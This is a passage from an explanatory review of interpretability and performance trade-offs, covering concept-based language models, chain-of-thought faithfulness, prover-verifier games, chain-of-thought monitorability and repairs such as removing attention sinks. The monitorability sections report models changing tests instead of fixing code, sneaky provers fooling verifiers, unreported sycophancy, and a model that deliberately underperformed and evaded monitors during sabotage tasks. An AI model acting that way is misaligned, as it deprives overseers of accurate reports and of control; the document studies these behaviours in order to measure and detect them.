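Guide Labs also compared the finished model with open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table shows average benchmark scores before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer requests. The before and after scores come from different sets of tests.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
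|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling comes within about 10% of the other models on average. This matches the first column, where Steerling scores 11% below the others' average of 57.8. But the gap varies widely between models, from a lead over LLaMA2 to a deficit of nearly 16 points against OLMo 2. After instruction tuning, Steerling scores 26% below the others' average of 45.4.

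These gaps don't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the other models also differ from Steerling in their data, training methods and computation, any of which could help or hurt. Guide Labs blames some of Steerling's weak results on decisions unrelated to concepts. The original training text contained little mathematics or code, and late in training the program hid so many tokens that scores on general knowledge fell. A further round of training on 150 billion tokens, with a better mixture of text and less hiding, raised the average score by about 10 points. A fairer test would be to train the same eight-billion-weight model twice on the same data, with and without the concept layer.

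The company itself ran the scaling experiments and tested Steerling, but it took most of the other models' scores from their developers' reports. Independent researchers could test the claims by repeating the smaller paired experiments, which hold the data and the type of model constant.

### Whether the named concepts are real causes

The concept layer explains only the last step. If "criminal trials" raises the score of "verdict", a reader still doesn't know why the transformer activated "criminal trials", and the transformer is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues accept this and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

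The names may be wrong even for that last step. Saralajew and colleagues found that in bird classifiers, a score labelled as another body part could depend largely on the bird's head. A language model could likewise activate "criminal trials" in response to something else that often appears in the same passages.

Madsen and colleagues base their reply on a definition of inherent interpretability with five conditions. Three concern causes. The quantities in the explanation must be part of the model's computation, the explanation must correctly predict the effect of changing them, and those changes must resemble situations that occurred in training. The other two concern meaning. The names given to the quantities must accurately describe what they encode, and the explanation must cover enough of the prediction.

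This makes Steerling's explanations different from those of a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal numbers. A probe can show that a model contains information about trials even if the model never uses it. Steerling does use its "criminal trials" concept, because the concept's contribution is one of the numbers in the sum. Explanations found after training can also be unstable. Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders, which break a trained model's internal numbers into simpler features, found different features when they started from different random numbers.

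Meeting the three conditions about causes does not rule out leakage. If a concept called "sports" also carried hidden information about gender, the explanation would still correctly predict the effect of turning the concept up or down. Madsen and colleagues try to prevent this by sometimes feeding the true labels to the output layer during training, so that the model's own scores are less likely to carry extra information. They did this at least half the time during the first and longest stage of training.

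The main evidence that the names fit is the words each concept favours. A language model rated how well those words matched each name, and Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5. This tests what a concept leads Steerling to write, but not what makes the transformer activate the concept.

Steering experiments give more direct evidence about causes. The researchers added the numbers representing a concept to the transformer's layers to see whether the model would write about that concept. After the first stage of training, steering produced more of the desired concept than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Steering was also unreliable for rarer concepts, and roughly a third never activated at any strength the researchers tried.

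Having named concepts in the last step had not been enough to make the model respond properly when someone changed them earlier in the network. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering. In the final model, the score for the concept rose to 1.25 and the score for quality to 1.06. In a comparison on a shorter run, this training left other benchmark scores almost unchanged, so the extra control appears to have reduced performance only slightly.

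### Explaining predictions with training examples

Another approach is to explain a prediction by pointing to training text instead of concepts. It resembles the prototype networks for images, which let a person compare part of a new photograph with a stored one.

In PRISM, which Ley and colleagues introduced in 2026, the model forms each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes. According to Madsen and colleagues, each prototype is tied to a group of similar training examples, and the model can add prototypes but not subtract them. Someone who questions a prediction can look up the prototypes behind it and read the examples. PRISM finds relevant training text about 500 times faster than standard methods for estimating how each example influenced a trained model.

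After Steerling writes text, a separate search can retrieve similar training passages, but these passages play no part in the model's computation. Madsen and colleagues say that the passages did not necessarily cause the output. PRISM's prototypes are linked more directly to its output, although an opaque network still selects which ones to use. PRISM is also much smaller than Steerling, which has eight billion weights, so its results are weak evidence of how much prototypes would reduce performance at that scale.

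### How the two results fit together

OpenAI's result and Guide Labs' result look contradictory only if "interpretable" means the same thing in both.

| | Sparse transformer | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can follow | Every connection used in a simple task | The step from named concepts to a token's score |
| What stays opaque | Larger circuits and more complicated behaviour | The transformer, the unknown concepts and the residual |
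| Main comparison | A dense model with the same pretraining loss | Open models of similar size |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | About 10% lower benchmark scores, from less computation |

The sparse design restricts every part of the network, so every prediction has to pass through a small number of connections that current hardware processes inefficiently. Steerling leaves the network's computation unrestricted and reorganises only the result. The performance trade-off is therefore unlikely to be the same for both.

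The teams also match their models on different quantities. Gao and colleagues compare models with the same loss, and the sparse model needs more computation to reach it. Guide Labs compares models with similar numbers of weights, though Steerling used less computation than the others. Neither main comparison directly measures how much performance a company with a fixed budget would lose by choosing the interpretable model. Guide Labs' smaller experiments come closest, because they compare models with and without concepts on the same data.

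Both designs lost performance when the researchers tightened the constraint. Fewer non-zero weights raised the sparse model's loss, and removing the residual made Guide Labs' models worse. Steerling's performance loss looks small partly because its designers kept the residual, which nobody can read. Steerling might satisfy a lawyer who wants to know which named topics influenced a sentence, but not an engineer who needs to rule out a hidden rule inside the model. The sparse models come closer to what the engineer needs, but so far only for tasks as simple as closing a quotation.

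## Accuracy and readability of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the explanation their users see most often, and writing it also makes the answers more accurate, so it looks like an exception to the claimed trade-off between performance and transparency. Training a model for accuracy can still make its reasoning harder to read, and even readable reasoning may leave out something that determined the answer.

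### Reasoning before and after the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models reason better if the prompt contains a few worked examples. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only the answer. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

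Eight such examples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The method helped little on one-step problems, and it made most models with fewer than 10 billion weights worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Newer reasoning models learn to write a chain of thought during training, so they don't need the examples.

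The gain has several possible explanations. The worked examples might help the model access relevant knowledge, or the extra text might simply give it more computation, because a transformer runs through its layers again for every token. Wei and colleagues tested these possibilities by changing the examples in the prompt. The table shows the results for LaMDA, a model with 137 billion weights, on GSM8K and on the task of joining the last letters of two words.

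| What the examples showed | Maths problems | Last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% | not tested |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 77.5% |

The most informative control put the reasoning after the answer. The model received the same explanations, so it had the same reminders of relevant knowledge, but it had to answer before writing any reasoning of its own. The gain disappeared. Reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first, because it then becomes part of the input for every later token. For example, once the model has written "3 apples left", it can use the 3 in its next step.

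Explanations that follow the answer may still teach a model something about the task. Lampinen and colleagues (2022) added such explanations to the examples in a prompt and compared them with scrambled versions. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, explanations after the answer raised success from 80.8% to 83.3% on one task, which was to turn requests into plans for a robot. Reasoning before the answer raised it to 91.7%.

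The dots show that extra tokens alone are not enough, but they don't show that the model needs words. The model wrote one dot for each character of the equation, which probably gave it less extra computation than a full chain of thought. Dots also can't store intermediate results. On easier sets of maths problems, writing only an equation gave some or most of the gain. The benefit therefore seems to come from computation that records useful intermediate results, whether in sentences or another form. People can read the sentences, but Wei and colleagues describe interpretability as "just a side effect".

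They also read 50 of LaMDA's correct answers to maths problems and found that the reasoning was sound in nearly all of them. They caution that this may not hold for multiple-choice questions, where a model can more easily reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Correct solutions that people struggled to check

These experiments did not reward the models for correct answers. Developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can take any form that leads to a rewarded answer.

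*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible.

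To measure this, the researchers asked 75 people to judge whether solutions from different stages of training were correct. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and had 45 seconds per solution. The researchers recorded how often the judgements were right and how long the correct ones took. They paid people for completing the task, did not tell them whether their judgements were right, and limited each person to four hours to reduce learning and fatigue. They left out four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

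People became slower and less accurate at checking a model's solutions as its training progressed, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from highly trained models as on those from less trained ones.

Part of this increase may come from the scoring. The researchers classed a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but told people to judge the whole solution. Someone who rejected a muddled argument with a correct answer may therefore have been marked wrong. The time limit also matters, since a person with ten minutes might judge a long solution much better.

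### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions easy to check, a property they call legibility. They used a game between a large model called the prover and a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation. The verifier took the place of a human checker.

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong. The verifier learns to give the right ones higher scores.
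2. The prover then trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. This continues until the sneaky solutions are as convincing to the verifier as the helpful ones.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting weights and begin another round.

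Because of the resets, only the verifier's data changes between rounds. A trick that worked in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. In one problem, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. One from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, giving the father's age as 75. The later mistake is harder to spot because all the arithmetic is correct.

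The game could reduce accuracy because of how it rewards the helpful prover. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1, for an average of 1. A solution that scores above the average receives the difference between its score and the average if it is correct, and the negative of that difference if it is wrong. The first solution would receive +2 if correct, and the second would receive −1 if wrong. Every solution below the average receives −1 even if it is correct, so the prover gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier scores poorly.

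### The legibility tax

By the end of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those from before the training, and the prover had become more accurate. But according to OpenAI, its accuracy rose only half as much as that of the model trained purely for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy from making solutions checkable a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained purely for correct answers.

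That loss is large, but it depends on the method. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and when it was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable. The researchers say they may not have found the best settings for either case. They tested only one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers.

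Kirchner and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the legibility tax because the prover had to use its chain of thought both to find the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggest letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They first trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier while keeping the solver's answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. An ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%, but its prover wasn't allowed to reason privately before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could explain much of the low score. They also ran no tests with people, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could check the translations.

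Separating the two jobs also changes what the reader learns, because the translator's proof is a post-hoc explanation of the solver's answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which 99.8% of the test translations did. This standard is weaker than requiring the proof to match what the solver computed, because many valid proofs can lead to the same number. A valid proof is enough for a student who wants to confirm a sum, but an engineer who wants to know why the solver makes a certain kind of mistake needs the original reasoning, which may be unreadable.

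### Paying for informative reasoning with computation

Developers often read a chain of thought to find out what a model is doing, rather than to check its answer. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, but it changes the tests instead. The results may look fine, but the chain of thought may reveal that the model planned to change the tests. There is too much text for people to read, so a second model usually acts as the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and final answers.

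Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor because OpenAI's monitors were models looking for specific behaviour, and a longer text gave them more evidence. This is compatible with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that solutions became longer and less readable, since their readers were people with 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. A chain of thought can therefore be informative to a monitor and still be too long for a person to check.

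OpenAI also measured what must be given up to make reasoning more informative. It pretrained models with amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about a hundred, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding tasks. It ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared models that performed equally well. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the performance of a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

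A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning inside the network. A smaller model has to write more of its reasoning down, and it needs so many more tokens to match the larger model that it uses more computation overall. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of performance. A developer with spare computation could have the large model reason for longer instead of switching to a small one. The large model would perform slightly better than the small one, but its reasoning would be less informative. The company describes choosing the small model as giving up a little capability for much higher monitorability.

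These results may not apply to every use. OpenAI trained each model only once, so the medium-sized model's departure from the trend could be chance. The performance tests covered the same subjects as the training, so a smaller model might lose more performance on unfamiliar subjects. OpenAI also left out waiting time, which matters when a user needs a quick answer.

Reinforcement learning itself seemed to do little harm to monitorability, which rose at first and then stayed roughly level in two of OpenAI's large training runs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading models scored high on legibility, meaning whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same output. A language model assigned the scores, so they are estimates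 of what people could follow. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, say their measure can't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

### Readable reasoning that leaves out the cause

A chain of thought can be clear and still be unfaithful. Suppose a student asks a model to check an essay and adds that she thinks it's excellent. The model might praise the essay because of that remark, while its chain of thought discusses only the essay's structure and evidence. Every sentence of the reasoning could be clear and true, but the reasoning would still omit the reason for the praise.

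Some of OpenAI's 2025 evaluations test for omissions like this by changing something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and checking whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. The models' reasoning was generally informative, but monitorability was very low on Scruples, a task about sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user. A good average score therefore doesn't mean a monitor can reliably detect sycophancy.

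Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether a hint had affected its answer, gave monitors more information. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, and the reply alone helped less. OpenAI concludes that models disclose less in their answers than in their reasoning.

Wei and colleagues' experiment with the order of reasoning is consistent with this. It shows that written steps can help produce an answer, but other influences may still affect the answer without appearing in the text. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on the chain of thought may make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

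### Reasoning without words

The 2025 results suggested that developers could keep improving models without making their reasoning less informative. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakened that conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and says that its monitorability is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, goes further and reports a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Astra scored below Sol for most output lengths, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

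According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It says preserving monitorability remains a core goal, but developers also need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

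Astra's design has raised a further concern because part of the model is a looped transformer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. An ordinary transformer runs through its layers once before writing each token, whereas a looped transformer repeats a block of layers several times. Each pass can do some of the reasoning that the model would otherwise write out, but people can't read the internal numbers that go from one pass to the next.

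Those numbers can hold intermediate results, which a row of dots can't, so the failure of the dots in 2022 is no reason to expect wordless reasoning to fail. Kahn reports that, in some studies, looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. If that held for the largest models, a developer using a standard transformer would need two to ten times as much computation for the same performance. But Kahn doesn't name the studies or say how they made the comparison, so the range is only a rough guide to what a frontier developer would save.

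Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay readable. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

It isn't clear how much looping contributed to Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention looping, and Astra differs from Sol in its training as well as its design. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to train looped and ordinary versions of a model on the same data and compare their monitorability at equal performance. OpenAI is releasing data and code from its monitorability evaluations, which would let other developers run part of that comparison on their own models.

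## Case reports of failures explained and then repaired

The argument that explanation can improve performance starts with a limit of test scores, which show that a system fails but not why. An explanation can identify the cause, and engineers who know the cause have fewer repairs to try.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) gave an early version of this argument for deep learning in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that weaknesses are harder to find in a black box, and that two models with the same score may rely on very different features. They cautiously concluded that "one can even claim" that the better people understand why models fail, the easier it becomes to improve them. Their experiments compared two ways of making attribution maps and did not measure how quickly anyone repaired a model.

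### How much time an explanation saves

Suppose a classifier fails on photographs from a new hospital, and its engineers can think of ten possible causes, all equally likely. Trying one repair takes a day, and a test then shows whether it worked. If they try the repairs in random order, they need 5.5 days on average.

Now suppose an explanation method takes half a day and identifies the right cause 60% of the time. The engineers try the repair for the identified cause first. If the explanation is right, they finish after 1.5 days. If it is wrong, they still have nine causes to work through, which takes another five days on average, or 6.5 in all. The average time is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 3.5 days.

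If the explanation is right only 20% of the time, the average is 5.5 days, the same as with no explanation. Below 20%, the method is slower than having no explanation. A random guess would be right 10% of the time, so an explanation can be right twice as often as chance and still save no time.

The break-even point depends on how long each repair takes to try. In the table, the explanation always takes half a day, or four working hours.

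| Time to try one repair | Average without explanation | Average with an explanation that is right 60% of the time | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.5 hours | 7 hours | 90% |
| 1 day | 5.5 days | 3.5 days | 20% |
| 12 days | 66 days | 36.5 days | 11% |

Engineers may as well try every repair when each is quick to test, but almost any explanation better than a guess is worth having when each repair requires retraining a large network.

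The example depends on three assumptions that often fail in practice: the true cause is on the engineers' list, a test can show whether a repair worked, and the engineers have no easier way to shorten the list, such as sorting the system's mistakes by type.

### An image network redesigned after its makers looked inside

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that without understanding how image networks worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. Zeiler and Fergus examined the network that Krizhevsky and colleagues had used to set a record on ImageNet in 2012. Its first layer slid small filters across the photograph, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge. The filters were 11 pixels wide and moved 4 pixels at a time (the stride).

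Zeiler and Fergus visualized what a unit responded to by keeping its output, setting the rest of its layer to zero and running the network's operations backwards to the pixels. The pictures showed that the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. They also showed aliasing in the second layer, meaning false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart, which they attributed to the stride of 4. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 pixels and the stride to 2, and the new pictures looked cleaner.

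They measured top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The error was 18.1% for their copy of the original network, close to the published figure, and 16.5% for the redesigned network.

The new filters and stride may not account for all of the improvement. Krizhevsky and colleagues had split their network across two graphics processors, which left some connections out of the third, fourth and fifth layers. Zeiler and Fergus also restored those connections in the redesigned network, and they did not test the changes separately.

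In the same experiments, Zeiler and Fergus also resized layers of the new network in four ways that were not based on the pictures. Widening the middle layers lowered the error from 16.5% to 16.0%, and the other three changes raised it to between 16.9% and 17.6%. The best resizing therefore lowered the error by 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 points for the set of changes that included the visual diagnosis. This is only a loose comparison with trial and error, since the resizings were also meant to show which layers mattered. But training took about 12 days on one graphics processor, so each wrong guess took a lot of time.

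Later accounts are simpler. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes work before 2013 as mainly trial and error and attributes Zeiler and Fergus's gains to the new filter size and stride. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) is more cautious about such visualization methods because their inventors usually interpret the pictures themselves, and do so by eye.

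### A horse classifier that read a copyright tag

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, but he turned out in 1907 to be reading his questioner's body language. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found an image classifier that identified horses correctly for a similarly bad reason.

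The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the small patches of a photograph statistically and then takes a weighted sum. It scored 80.45 out of 100 for recognising horses on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and a deep neural network scored 81.60. Attribution maps showed that the neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The tag was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that will not hold when the model is used.

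Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this diagnosis by editing photographs. The classifier stopped recognising the horse in a picture after they erased the tag, and it labelled a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. These edits are stronger evidence than a judgement by eye because they show that the tag changed the output.

An engineer who studied only the classifier's mistakes could easily have missed the tag, because the classifier got the tagged horses right. There was a hint in the scores, where the classifier was 13 points behind the neural network on cows, 24 on sheep and 34 on dogs, but only about one point behind on horses. An engineer couldn't have identified the cause from that hint alone, though, and the two models were also nearly level on chairs and sofas.

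Few engineers would have included a copyright tag in a list of ten likely causes. In the worked example, the explanation only changes the order in which engineers try the repairs, but here it added the true cause to the list. Engineers might never have found that cause otherwise.

Reading attribution maps one by one can also miss failures. People had looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing anything wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues then used a program to sort the maps into groups, and one unusual group showed that the network was recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue border that software had added to make the photographs square.

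### When a successful repair lowers the score

Erasing a tag from a photograph doesn't repair the classifier, and a real repair might lower its test score. Suppose a classifier recognises every tagged horse and 70% of the others, and a fifth of the horses in the test set have tags. It recognises 76% of them overall (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70%). Engineers then retrain it to ignore the tag, and it recognises 73% of horses, tagged or not. Its test score has fallen by three percentage points, although its performance on a farm where no photograph has a tag has risen from 70% to 73%.

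Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, say that a successful repair should lower measured accuracy. They add that this makes a successful repair hard to distinguish from one that has merely disrupted the network. A team that judges repairs by the usual score could reject the right one, so the second assumption in the worked example fails.

They solved this by testing each model twice, on ordinary images and on images that all contained the shortcut. In one experiment, they trained networks to read handwritten digits after colouring a fifth of the training examples of one digit. The networks got about 99% right on ordinary test images. When Anders and colleagues coloured every test image, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Further training with coloured examples of every digit brought all of them back close to their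 ordinary accuracy. The shortcut had added only about 0.02 points to the score on ordinary images, so testing on those images alone could not have revealed the fault or confirmed the repair.

Repairing shortcuts learned from ImageNet had mixed results. Anders and colleagues compared repaired networks with networks given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. The networks had learned to associate Chinese characters printed across a picture with cartons, and a cutting pattern with jigsaw puzzles. In both cases the repair made the network clearly more accurate on images containing the shortcut, though accuracy with the jigsaw pattern still reached only about 50%. For a watermark common on pictures of garbage trucks, the repaired network's attribution maps shifted away from the watermark, but its accuracy barely changed. A more sensible-looking explanation therefore doesn't prove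 that performance has improved. A later section covers whether such automatic repairs work in general.

### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

Sometimes the available data cannot show what the repaired model should predict. Samek and colleagues describe a case that Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015, in which a model predicting pneumonia patients' risk of death learned that people with asthma and heart problems were much less likely to die than healthy people. The pattern was real. Doctors had watched these patients closely because they were vulnerable, and the extra care had saved lives.

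A test on held-out patients would not expose this fault, because the same doctors had given the patients with asthma in that group the same extra care. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma died, compared with 11% of those without it. A prediction of 5% for the next patient with asthma is right if she gets the same care. If a hospital uses the prediction to send her home, she loses the care that kept the death rate low.

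The explanation showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but someone with medical knowledge had to recognize that this was dangerous. According to Samek and colleagues, a doctor would have spotted the problem at once, but a programmer might have taken the link for a discovery.

Samek and colleagues do not describe a repair, and making one would be difficult. In a GAM, asthma has its own term, so an analyst could set that term to zero. This would make the model less accurate on the hospital's records, in which patients with asthma did die less often. Zero may also be the wrong value. The term should reflect the risk these patients face without extra care, but nearly all of them received it, so the records contain little information about that risk. Deleting the asthma column and refitting the model might not help, because the model could recover the same pattern from a related column,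 such as inhaler prescriptions.

### Engineers who corrected the data on New York's manholes

Rudin's main example of explanation improving accuracy is predicting manhole fires in New York, which is also her example of a noisy problem. She began working on it in 2007, with data that included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, accounting records for electrical cables and results from a new inspection programme. These sources were hard to combine.

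Rudin reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed version of the data. The advantage of logistic regression was that the team could show the model to the power company's engineers. Rudin says their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model predicts that manholes with older cables are safer. An engineer who knows the accounting system might point out that the date on file is the purchase date, not the installation date. The team can then correct the dates, which gives every algorithm better data, and refit the model.

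Rudin argues that benchmarks do not show this benefit because they keep the data fixed, while analysts in real projects improve the data after seeing the results. She says that the trade-off was reversed in this project, and that the most accurate models her team found were sparse ones with meaningful features developed over several rounds.

She calls the performance improvements significant but doesn't give their size. "Refining the problem" may also have changed what the models were predicting, in which case the scores before and after are not directly comparable. The engineers might have found the same faults by reading a sample of the raw records. A team could also, in principle, use a readable model to help clean the data and then train a black box on the corrected data and deploy that. Judging by Rudin's 1% figure, it would probably have gained little by doing so.

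### Attention sinks in language models

The most recent repair by language-model developers has a less orderly history. An attention layer copies information through several heads. In each head, the softmax function turns the scores for earlier tokens into positive weights that always add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant.

An attention head that detects opening quotation marks has nothing relevant to attend to in a text without one. If it spreads its weight over ten irrelevant tokens, it adds a mixture of their information. Models learn to avoid this by putting most of the weight on a single token, usually the first, whose stored values are close to zero. If 95% of the weight goes to this token, called an attention sink, the head adds almost nothing.

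*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Xiao and colleagues with formally identifying attention sinks in 2023. In the ungated model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

Knowing the cause suggests a repair, which is to give attention heads another way to do nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found that it reduced extreme attention in smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss has an extra learned term in each head's softmax that can absorb unwanted weight, and *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes this term as serving the same purpose as a sink.

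Qiu and colleagues reached a similar repair through a process closer to trial and error followed by explanation. They wanted to know how much gates contribute to a model, because earlier designs had combined gates with other changes. A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0.1 lets through a tenth of a head's output. They compared more than 30 variants, found the best place to put the gate, and then worked out why it helped.

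The table compares some of these variants in a model with 15 billion weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Variant | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Gate on the output, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the stored values | 5.820 | 29.7% |
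| Gate on the output, same for every text | 5.917 | 36.4% |

The model's larger size alone does not explain the gain. The best gate added about 200 million weights, but adding twice that many to other parts of the network lowered perplexity only to 5.964. A version of the gate with one number per head added 1.6 million weights and lowered perplexity to 5.792.

But removing the sink explains only part of the gain. The shared gate achieved about 85% of the improvement in perplexity even though the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to two other properties of the gate. It adds a non-linear step between two weighted sums that would otherwise collapse into one, and it lets each head block most of its output when that output isn't relevant to the current token.

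The repair made more difference on texts longer than those the models had trained on. On a test of long documents, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the longest length used in training. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model depends on its sinks, which adapt poorly to longer texts, but say they have no rigorous explanation. Sinks may do no harm within the trained length, so it isn't obvious that they are a failure until someone uses the model on longer texts.

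Later experiments tested the diagnosis more directly. If a sink is a switch that a head operates in response to the text, only a gate that also responds to the text should make it unnecessary. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates that depended on the model's current internal numbers eliminated sinks, while fixed gates, which depended only on a token's position or identity, left them in place.

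Knowing what the sink does also helps engineers avoid a bad repair. Sinks arise from normalisation, the steps, such as softmax, that rescale a network's numbers. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), removing normalisation eliminates the extreme values but makes models worse or less stable. Simply deleting the sink would do harm because the model was using it. Gates work better because they do the sink's job in another way.

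Researchers still disagree about why gates help. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* describes one group that credits the non-linearity and sparsity, and another that credits the removal of sinks and of massive activations, the extremely large internal values that often accompany sinks. Other researchers distinguish sinks that switch a head off from sinks that broadcast information, and think gates replace only the first kind. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) traces the effect to training, where the gate weakens the signal that would otherwise build up on the first token and produce massive activations. But in experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a gate on the stored values removed most of the massive activations and left much of the sink, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also found strong sinks without massive activations.

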